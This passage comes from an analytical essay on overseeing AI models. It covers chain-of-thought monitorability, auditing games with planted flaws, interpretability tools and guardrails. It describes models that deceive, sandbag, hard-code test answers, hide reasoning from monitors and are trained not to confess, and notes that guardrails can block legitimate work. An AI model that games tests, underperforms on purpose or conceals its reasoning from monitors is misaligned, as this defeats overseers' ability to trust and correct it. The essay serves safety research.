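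They gave two reasons to expect the text to be informative. First, by the depth argument, a model has to use its text as working memory when a task is hard enough, so a plan that takes many steps should leave traces there. Second, models learned to reason from human writing, and they often write down what they are doing even when they don't need to.

The habit is the weaker of the two, because training can remove it without making the model any less capable. The depth argument depends on the architecture and the difficulty of the task, which is why Korbak and colleagues asked developers to consider how design decisions, including new architectures, affect the text, and to measure and report those effects. Constantin notes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) that the European Union's code of practice makes such reporting part of a filing to the EU's AI Office. The *FMF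 Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the industry's Frontier Model Forum, also calls monitorability fragile and recommends treating it as one layer of protection among several.

The most common objection is that the text may not reflect the computation. Some tests put a hint in a question and check whether the model mentions using it. Models often follow an easy hint without mentioning it, but when using the hint takes work, such as a calculation, they write the work out. Emmons and colleagues first reported this pattern, and Dhoot, in *Where does hint following and concealment arise?*, recalls an earlier replication in which it held across eleven models. The depth argument predicts this pattern. It also means that when a simple thought is missing from the text, that is only weak evidence that the model didn't have it. A model can decide to flatter the user in one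 step without writing that down, but it probably has to write out a long plan to sabotage a codebase.

Text also leaves out information that the model has. In *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, Mason and Anand (2026) asked models from four families how confident they were in their answers. The models tended to express more confidence in fabrications than in facts, with AUCs between 0.28 and 0.36, where 0.5 is chance. The spread of the model's token probabilities distinguished the two much better, with an AUC of 0.757. Mason and Anand also prove that a supervisor who sees only text, and lacks the resources to check it, cannot reliably tell an honest answer from a plausible invention. These results concern what a model knows more than what it intends, but they are a reason to record token probabilities along with the reasoning, since doing so adds little overhead.

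A more serious objection is that training shapes the text. If developers penalise a model for writing about cheating while still rewarding the results of cheating, the easiest adjustment is to keep cheating and stop writing about it. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* tests a way to predict this by comparing what the reward for the text encourages with what the reward for the answer requires. The reasoning becomes less useful to a monitor only when the two conflict. The researchers trained models with different pairs of rewards on two tasks, hiding a backdoor in code and tracking a coin through many flips, and found that whether the rewards conflicted predicted how well a monitor would do.

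The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that OpenAI has committed to not applying direct training pressure to the reasoning text of its frontier models. This avoids the most obvious conflict, but training on the answers still puts indirect pressure on the reasoning because the same weights produce both.

Training can also make reasoning easier to monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards a model for reasoning that helps predict its output. For example, if reading the reasoning raises the probability of the answer from 0.2 to 0.8, the text carries $\ln 4$, or about 1.4 nats, of information about the answer. No monitor takes part in this training, so the model isn't learning to satisfy one. The team tested the method on three models whose reasoning had been deliberately made harder to monitor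 by other training, and monitorability improved in all three. A model could presumably still write text that predicts its answer well but omits the reason for it.

### Measuring monitorability

A model is monitorable to the extent that a monitor can tell what it is doing. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, describes three kinds of test for this. The first changes the input, for example by adding a hint, and checks whether the monitor can tell from the reasoning that the change affected the answer. The second uses problems with known solution methods and checks whether the monitor can identify which one the model used. The third checks whether the monitor can predict a property of the result, such as whether the model's code cheats on its tests.

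Their metric multiplies the share of real cases that the monitor catches by the share of innocent cases that it leaves alone:

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{true positive rate} \times \text{true negative rate}$$

A monitor's score is the share of cases it catches multiplied by the share of innocent ones it clears, so a monitor that catches 80 percent and clears 90 percent scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores zero, and one that flips a coin scores 0.25. Monitors that read the model's reasoning did better than those that saw only its actions, and longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. Guan and colleagues concluded that frontier models were generally, though not perfectly, monitorable.

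These tests measure what a model's reasoning reveals today. In November 2026, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* studied where monitorability comes from, using two indirect measures. The first is how well a model solves problems without writing any reasoning. The second is controllability, or how well it follows instructions about its reasoning text, such as leaving out a certain word. A model that scores high on both could do more without written reasoning and have more control over what its written reasoning shows. High scores don't show that it would do either, and the researchers call both measures imperfect.

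They found that lower pretraining loss and some architecture changes improve unwritten reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase controllability. They expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

The finding about controllability seems to conflict with an earlier one. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that models were surprisingly bad at controlling their reasoning, and that controllability fell quickly with more training after pretraining. Both results can hold if the kind of training matters more than the amount. The March study did not try training models specifically to control their reasoning.

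The finding about pretraining matters more for design, because every developer tries to lower the loss. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence that lower loss goes with worse monitorability. The effect seems to be gradual. A fit across 35 open-weight models suggests that a model needs about 4.2 times as many weights to double the length of task it can do without writing out its reasoning, and nearly 120 times as many to increase that length tenfold.

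But loss has started to fall quickly again. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki published OpenAI's internal figures, and Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that they barely moved from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, a span of almost three years, then improved sharply up to GPT-6.2. In those years most progress came from later training and from longer written reasoning. Readable reasoning may have been so useful partly because pretraining had stalled. (The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI admits that it had little held-out text to measure on.)

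*Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's system card, which reports that Astra is less monitorable than earlier models on the standard tests. Kahn reports that Pachocki had said monitoring could become harder for reasons that don't depend on changes in architecture, and the effect of pretraining is one such reason. But outsiders can't tell how much recurrent depth contributed to Astra's decline without a version of the model that has no loops. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, found that many of the properties that make frontier models monitorable are weakening, some faster than expected.

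*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes four indicators of how well a model's reasoning can be monitored: whether the reasoning is in natural language, whether it is faithful, how often monitors detect misbehaviour, and how much detection improves when monitors can read the reasoning. Its audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none of them publishes all four.

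### What a developer gives up

Large models do not currently seem to lose accuracy by reasoning in text instead of continuous thought, since Fan and colleagues found that written reasoning is more accurate in models with more than a billion weights. Written reasoning may be slower, though. In the GPT-2 experiments, continuous thought took about a third as many generation steps, so written reasoning could take about three times as long on similar problems. Nobody has shown that the same ratio holds for a frontier model working for hours.

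There is no public figure for the gain from recurrent depth. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reports that the technique improved Astra's performance, and Kahn says it saves considerable computing power. OpenAI's published comparisons are between whole models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 72.6 percent on a test of computer use, taking roughly 40 minutes per task, while its predecessor scored 65.7 percent and took roughly 75 minutes. Pretraining, reinforcement learning and architecture all changed between the two models, so recurrent depth could account for most of that gain or almost none.

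Looping four layers 32 times takes as much arithmetic as running 128 layers once. It saves memory, because the model stores only four layers' weights, but it saves arithmetic only if the model can be smaller or write less. If looping doubles the work per token, the model has to write half as much text to break even. A developer who refuses loops could add ordinary layers instead and use more memory. That would give up less capability than refusing loops alone, but it would add about as much hidden depth as looping, so a rule against looping makes little sense without a limit on depth as well.

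A limit on depth still wouldn't prevent better pretraining from improving a model's unwritten reasoning. To prevent that, a developer would have to stop lowering the pretraining loss, which would sacrifice far more capability. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates that open-weight reasoning models with the same pretraining loss have improved 52 percent as fast as the open-weight frontier, with an interval from 35 to 75 percent. If that carried over to closed models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap on loss would roughly halve the pace of progress.

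Developers can also use a smaller model and let it reason at greater length. Guan and colleagues found that a smaller model with longer reasoning could match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor, though it needed more compute in total. Developers can limit this extra compute to tasks where they need to read the reasoning, but the smaller model must be capable of doing those tasks.

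A developer could get the missing number for looping without much difficulty by training an ordinary and a looped model with the same compute, putting no limit on how much either writes, and comparing their scores at equal running cost. Measuring g-mean² on the same pair would show how much readability was lost for the gain. OpenAI is in a good position to run that comparison, since it has already had to decide how much looping to allow.

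## Whether these designs make oversight easier

Training a looped and an ordinary model side by side would show how much harder looping makes a model to read, but not how much this matters for oversight. Readability helps oversight only if it lets people catch problems they would otherwise miss.

### What would count as a benefit

A fair test compares two teams of overseers, one examining the safer design and the other examining an ordinary model with the best post-hoc tools available. The safer design makes oversight easier if its overseers catch more problems without raising more false alarms, at the same total cost and with equally useful model output.

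A fair comparison between a safer design and an ordinary model requires a serious attempt to inspect the ordinary model, because almost any design looks good next to one that nobody has seriously tried to inspect. The comparison also has to count compute as a cost, since a developer who spends 100 times as much on a weight-sparse model could have spent that money on auditors. It has to measure useful output too, because a model that refuses every request gives overseers no misbehavior to catch.

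The best tool for an ordinary model may not look inside it at all. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, point out that a tool that reads a model's internals can seem to work when simply asking the model would have revealed just as much. They therefore compare each tool with an overseer who sees the same questions and answers but has no tool. They also prove a limit on the gain in accuracy when predicting a model's decisions:

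$$\text{Acc}_{\text{with tool}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}} \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2} I}$$

Here $I$ is the information, in nats, that the tool's output adds to what the overseer already has. It can be zero even when an explanation is completely accurate. If $I$ is 0.005 nats, even a perfect overseer gains at most 5 percentage points.

### Searching for planted flaws

Researchers measure these gains with auditing games, in which one team trains a hidden flaw into a model and another tries to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 game run by Marks and colleagues in which three of four teams found a model's hidden objective of exploiting its reward system. The work took tens of researcher-hours, according to *Diff Mining* (2026).

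*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports on a later, harder game at the UK AI Security Institute. Auditors examined five models, some of which deliberately underperformed on tests while the others were harmless. They classified only one of the five correctly, and two after they were allowed to train the models.

Human auditors can play each game only once, so Sheshadri and colleagues replaced them with an AI agent. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 flaws, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to confess. The agent could chat with a model and use one other tool. It then had ten guesses at the flaw.

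| Additional tool | Flaw found |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many raw-text openings for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many prompts to write the user's side of a chat | 53.2% |
| Many forced openings to the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Pushing the internal state towards "honesty" | 22.3% |

The three most successful methods used prompts written by a second language model and did not read the tested model's internals. Tools that read or changed those internals raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on average for the easiest group of models, but lowered it by almost 4 points for models with the strongest training against confession.

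One failure is relevant to designs with labelled concepts. A flawed model wrote code that passed tests by hard-coding the expected answers. A sparse autoencoder gave the agent a good clue, an active feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agent still asked generic questions about puzzles and code, and usually missed the flaw. More accurate labels would not have fixed this, because the agent already had a relevant label but didn't use it to ask more specific questions.

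Zhong and colleagues gave their auditors a more precise task, which was to predict a model's decisions after seeing ten others. The team trained 720 small Gemma models to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules, such as violating a safety policy only when oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is high. Some of the models explained their rule truthfully, some gave no explanation, and some confidently cited a false rule based on entirely different facts.

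When the explanations were truthful, asking the model worked at least as well as any internal tool. When they were false or missing, methods that measure how sensitive the decision is to each input improved accuracy by 3 to 5 points. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit.

### Flaws nobody planted

Planted flaws may be unusually easy or hard to find, so *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studied mistakes and oddities that ordinary models already had. In one example, Gemma misdescribed the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. The function's parameters were named "max" and "min", but it did not use them as a maximum and minimum. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", Gemma made the error in only 1 of 30 attempts.

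The researchers then had a predictor, itself a language model, judge whether edits like this would change a model's behaviour. The predictor did as well from the conversation alone as when it also had any of three tools for examining the model's internals, including sparse autoencoders. The tools usually detected both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. One tool produces descriptions in plain English, and these identified the feature as a cause of the behaviour for only 0.6 percent of the edits that changed the behaviour.

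An interpretable design might do better here because its explanations describe causes. But Steerling-8B's explanations cover only the last step. An auditor could see that a concept raised the score of a wrong answer and still not know that the parameter's name had activated that concept.

The results also depend on how researchers plant a flaw. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, retrained 80 of the Pando models with a gentler method because the originals had become worse at ordinary conversation. They then tested the logit lens, which converts a model's intermediate states into likely next tokens. It improved most on the models whose general abilities recovered most. Across 19 models from another collection, the logit lens also tended to work better on models with better general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). Some of the poor results for internal tools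 may therefore reflect damage to the test models.

### The comparison nobody has made

All of these experiments used ordinary models. No known auditing game has used Steerling-8B, a weight-sparse transformer or a non-agentic predictor. The medical test of Steerling-8B came closest, but there researchers tried to correct known mistakes rather than discover a hidden flaw. The claim that interpretable designs make oversight easier is still an inference from the fact that people can read parts of them.

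For concept models, the experiment would be fairly cheap. Researchers could train the same flaws into Steerling-8B and an ordinary model that does equally well on everyday tasks, add some unflawed copies of each, and give auditors the same time and compute for each model. The researchers would have to check that this training hadn't damaged one design more than the other. If auditors found the flaw in 36 percent of ordinary models and 58 percent of concept models, the researchers would need about 75 flawed models of each kind for an 80 percent chance of a statistically significant result.

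An auditing game for LawZero's predictor would need a different kind of planted flaw, because a predictor has no conversation style or loyalties to corrupt. The predictor could, for example, underestimate the danger of one obscure chemical. Auditors could look for this flaw by rephrasing questions and reading the explainer's intermediate statements. A second team could search for the same flaw in an ordinary model that rates risks.

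### Ordinary models are easier to read than researchers assumed

Interpretable designs also face stronger competition from ordinary models than most researchers expected. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found small circuits made of ordinary neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. Earlier comparisons had measured each MLP's output, after the layer had mixed its neurons' values. Measuring the neurons before this mixing made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

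Their main task was choosing a verb that agrees with its subject, such as "are" after "the parents". They scored each circuit by

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{none})}{m(\text{model}) - m(\text{none})}$$

where $m$ is the model's preference for the correct verb, measured as a difference in logits. "None" means that every neuron is fixed at its average value, and "circuit" means that only the circuit's neurons vary normally. If the preference is 4 for the full model, 0 with no neurons varying and 3.8 for the circuit, the faithfulness is 0.95. With an improved method for ranking neurons, circuits of about 200 neurons came close to a perfect score. They were as small as circuits built from sparse autoencoder features, and nobody had to train an autoencoder.

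The same method traced how the model answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" It selected 257 neurons, and the researchers picked 23 whose descriptions seemed most meaningful. These fell into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". As expected, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states.

Individual neurons fit the labels less well than the groups do. One neuron in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group responds to words ending in "un". Arora and colleagues also acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

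Weight-sparse models still have a clear advantage in how few connections their circuits need. In Llama, the researchers needed about 100,000 connections between neurons to exceed 80 percent faithfulness on the verb task, while the string-closing circuit in Gao and colleagues' sparse model had nine. The tasks and models differ too much for a direct comparison, but the gap is so large that sparse training probably accounts for some of it. An overseer who only needs to know which neurons matter may do fine with an ordinary model, but one who needs to follow the computation step by step has more reason to want a sparse one.

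### Tracing tools that skip steps

Some post-hoc tools produce neat circuits that the model doesn't use. One popular tool, the cross-layer transcoder, replaces a model's MLPs with sparse features that can each write to several later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a test on a tiny network that the researchers built by hand, so they knew exactly how it worked. The network's first layer checks whether $a$ differs from $b$ and whether $c$ differs from $d$, and its second layer checks whether both are true.

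The transcoder reproduced the network's output on all 16 possible inputs, but it did so by acting as a lookup table. Its features went straight from the inputs to the final answer, so the resulting circuit had no second step. According to the researchers' LessWrong post, training encourages this because it penalizes each active feature but adds almost no penalty when an active feature writes to one more layer.

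The same problem may occur in real language models, though the evidence is indirect. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all of the transcoder's contributions to the answer came from its first two layers, whereas the contributions of a tool trained separately on each layer were spread evenly across layers. Nobody knows the true circuits in Gemma, so this doesn't prove that the transcoder skipped real steps.

A commenter on the post argued that an unfaithful circuit matters only if it makes wrong predictions about new inputs. Oversight often depends on those predictions. For example, an auditor may want to know whether a model works out that nobody is watching before it decides to cheat. If a tool left out that step, the model would appear to cheat automatically, and the auditor would wrongly expect it to keep cheating under observation.

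Designs with a built-in readable step avoid this error, at least for that step. Steerling-8B scores a token by adding up its concepts, so its explanation can't replace the sum with a shortcut. Drori's tests showed that pruned circuits in weight-sparse models don't have the same guarantee.

### Problems in the unread part

A readable component does little for oversight if the problem is in another part of the model. Post-hoc tools already have this difficulty. Shi and colleagues describe circuits that include "error nodes", which hold whatever a sparse autoencoder failed to reconstruct. Removing these nodes severely disrupts the model, so the readable part of the circuit depends on the unreadable part.

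Steerling-8B has a remainder too, but the finished model did nearly as well without it on several benchmarks, so overseers could switch it off for sensitive tasks. This is an advantage over a sparse autoencoder, although switching off the remainder would still leave the unlabelled concepts and all the layers underneath in place.

Keeping the remainder small on average is weaker protection, because a flaw that appears in one conversation in 10,000 could depend entirely on the remainder and hardly affect the average. Overseers would have to measure the remainder's share for each output and investigate the outputs where that share is unusual.

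The volume of output is another obstacle. Steerling-8B can list up to 160 concepts per token, so a 500-token answer comes with as many as 80,000 terms. That is too many for a person to read, so another language model would have to read them. That model might ignore useful terms, as the auditing agent ignored a good clue about hard-coded tests. Software can sort the terms by size or compare them with those for a normal answer, but someone still has to choose what to look for.

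### Training against the signal

Suppose developers find a concept that is active whenever a model deceives users, and penalise the model for activating it. The model could avoid the penalty by no longer deceiving users, or by representing the deception with other concepts or in the remainder. Steerling-8B's normal training doesn't create this problem, because it trains concepts to match the labels on a text, not to be inactive.

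Models can learn to misbehave without showing it in the signals that overseers read. Singhal and Kumar, in *Believe it or Not*, trained a small Gemma model to use hints in multiple-choice questions without mentioning them. It answered 98 percent of questions correctly with hints and 38 percent without, and its written reasoning gave plausible but invented justifications. In AuditBench, the agent found the flaw about 51 percent of the time in the easiest group of models and 22 percent of the time in the hardest group. The models in the hardest group had learned from examples of the flawed behaviour and then been trained with a penalty for confessing.

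In all of these experiments, researchers trained the models to conceal something, so the results show that concealment is possible, but not how often ordinary training would produce it. The experiments also looked only at what models write. It may be harder for a model to hide something from a tool that reads its internal state, but nobody has tested this on a concept model.

The usual remedy is to keep the signal out of training and use it only for detection. This is hard because developers also use detection results to choose which model to release. If half of a company's candidate models have a serious flaw and a detector catches 90 percent of those, discarding every model it flags reduces the flawed share from 50 to about 9 percent. But the detector has already missed every flawed model that remains, so running it again after release would find nothing. The company would need a second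 detector that wasn't used in the selection.

### Small circuits and large goals

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue that mechanistic interpretability rests on a flawed assumption and has produced little insight into how AI systems behave. They object that understanding small mechanisms doesn't add up to understanding what a complex system will do. An auditor who knew exactly how a model closes strings still would not know whether it secretly favours one country. Two months before the essay appeared, Google DeepMind announced that it was giving sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

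The objection is strongest against weight-sparse models, whose published circuits handle quotation marks, brackets and pronouns. Researchers used the bracket-counting circuit to predict errors in the full model, so small mechanisms can reveal something about behaviour. Nobody has yet predicted anything like a hidden loyalty this way. Concept models start from larger units, but very few of Steerling-8B's labels relate to alignment.

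In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) responds to critics of the field and writes that its success stories are multiplying quickly. Barez and colleagues are more cautious and say it is unclear whether current methods are suitable or sufficient for the failures that behavioural testing misses.

However, overseers may not need a complete theory of a model's goals. A single internal signal that reliably rises when a model deceives someone would be very useful, just as a blood test is useful to a doctor who doesn't understand the whole body. Auditing games can measure whether the signal works on new cases, even if the argument about mechanisms remains unsettled.

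### When the hard tasks go to another model

Even a design that wins an auditing game could improve oversight less than expected, because people will use something else for the tasks it can't do. The following numbers are invented. A company has 100 tasks, and each involves one problem that overseers should catch. The safer model can handle 60 of the tasks, and its overseers catch 90 percent of the problems. An opaque model handles the other 40, with a detection rate of 60 percent. Overall detection is

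$$0.6 \times 90\% + 0.4 \times 60\% = 78\%$$

That is better than the 60 percent the company would get by using the opaque model for everything, but well below the 90 percent the safer design would score in an auditing game.

The improvement shrinks if the problems are concentrated in the hard tasks, which seems likely because long tasks give a model more opportunity to go wrong. If the 40 hard tasks contain 80 of the 100 problems, overall detection is 66 percent. The company could also lose some of the improvement by moving its best overseers to the safer model. But if the problems are evenly spread, detection on the opaque model would have to fall from 60 percent to below 15 percent for overall detection to be worse than before.

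A safer model with limited abilities could therefore improve oversight more by replacing an opaque model in a few dangerous tasks than in many harmless ones.

### What a non-agentic guardrail would add

A guardrail avoids much of this problem because the opaque model still does the work while another system checks it. LawZero plans to start with a guardrail, but Catherine Saine, its vice-president of development and operations, told Patriquin that the organisation was still considering several ways to use its technology (*The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, 2026).

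In an example from Lu and Bengio, LawZero's guardrail checks an agent's proposal to install a software patch. An ordinary language model could also rate the patch's risk, so the guardrail has to outperform that kind of monitor to improve oversight.

*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) tests guardrails that forecast whether an agent's next action will lead to a risky situation and which safety rules it would break. Some gave useful protection, but the benefit varied between models and environments. The guardrails could also reduce the number of tasks the agent completed, and they cost substantially more to run. Relying more heavily on the forecasts did not steadily improve safety.

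Even a fairly accurate guardrail can get in the way by raising false alarms. If 10 of an agent's 10,000 actions are harmful, a guardrail that catches 90 percent of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones will block 9 harmful actions and about 100 harmless ones. Either the agent abandons some legitimate work, or people have to review more than 100 blocked actions to separate the harmful ones from the harmless ones.

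LawZero's predictor might be harder to influence than other monitors. An agent can argue that its action is safe, and a monitor trained to please people may accept the argument. LawZero expects that a phrase such as "I believe" would not sway its guardrail, but says that the guardrail's resistance to such tricks needs more study.

The predictor might also make different mistakes from other monitors, which would make it more useful as a second check. Two ordinary models with similar training may well share blind spots, including a tendency to trust or protect other AIs. A predictor that never learned to imitate or please people should be less likely to share that tendency. Like the other models, it would still have no information about a danger that nobody has written about.

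The comparison should therefore include cases where an agent argues for its own harmful action, and cases where the agent is a copy of the ordinary monitor. Both monitors should get the same compute and be allowed the same rate of false alarms. An ordinary monitor would probably do just as well at catching a plain command to delete a customer database.
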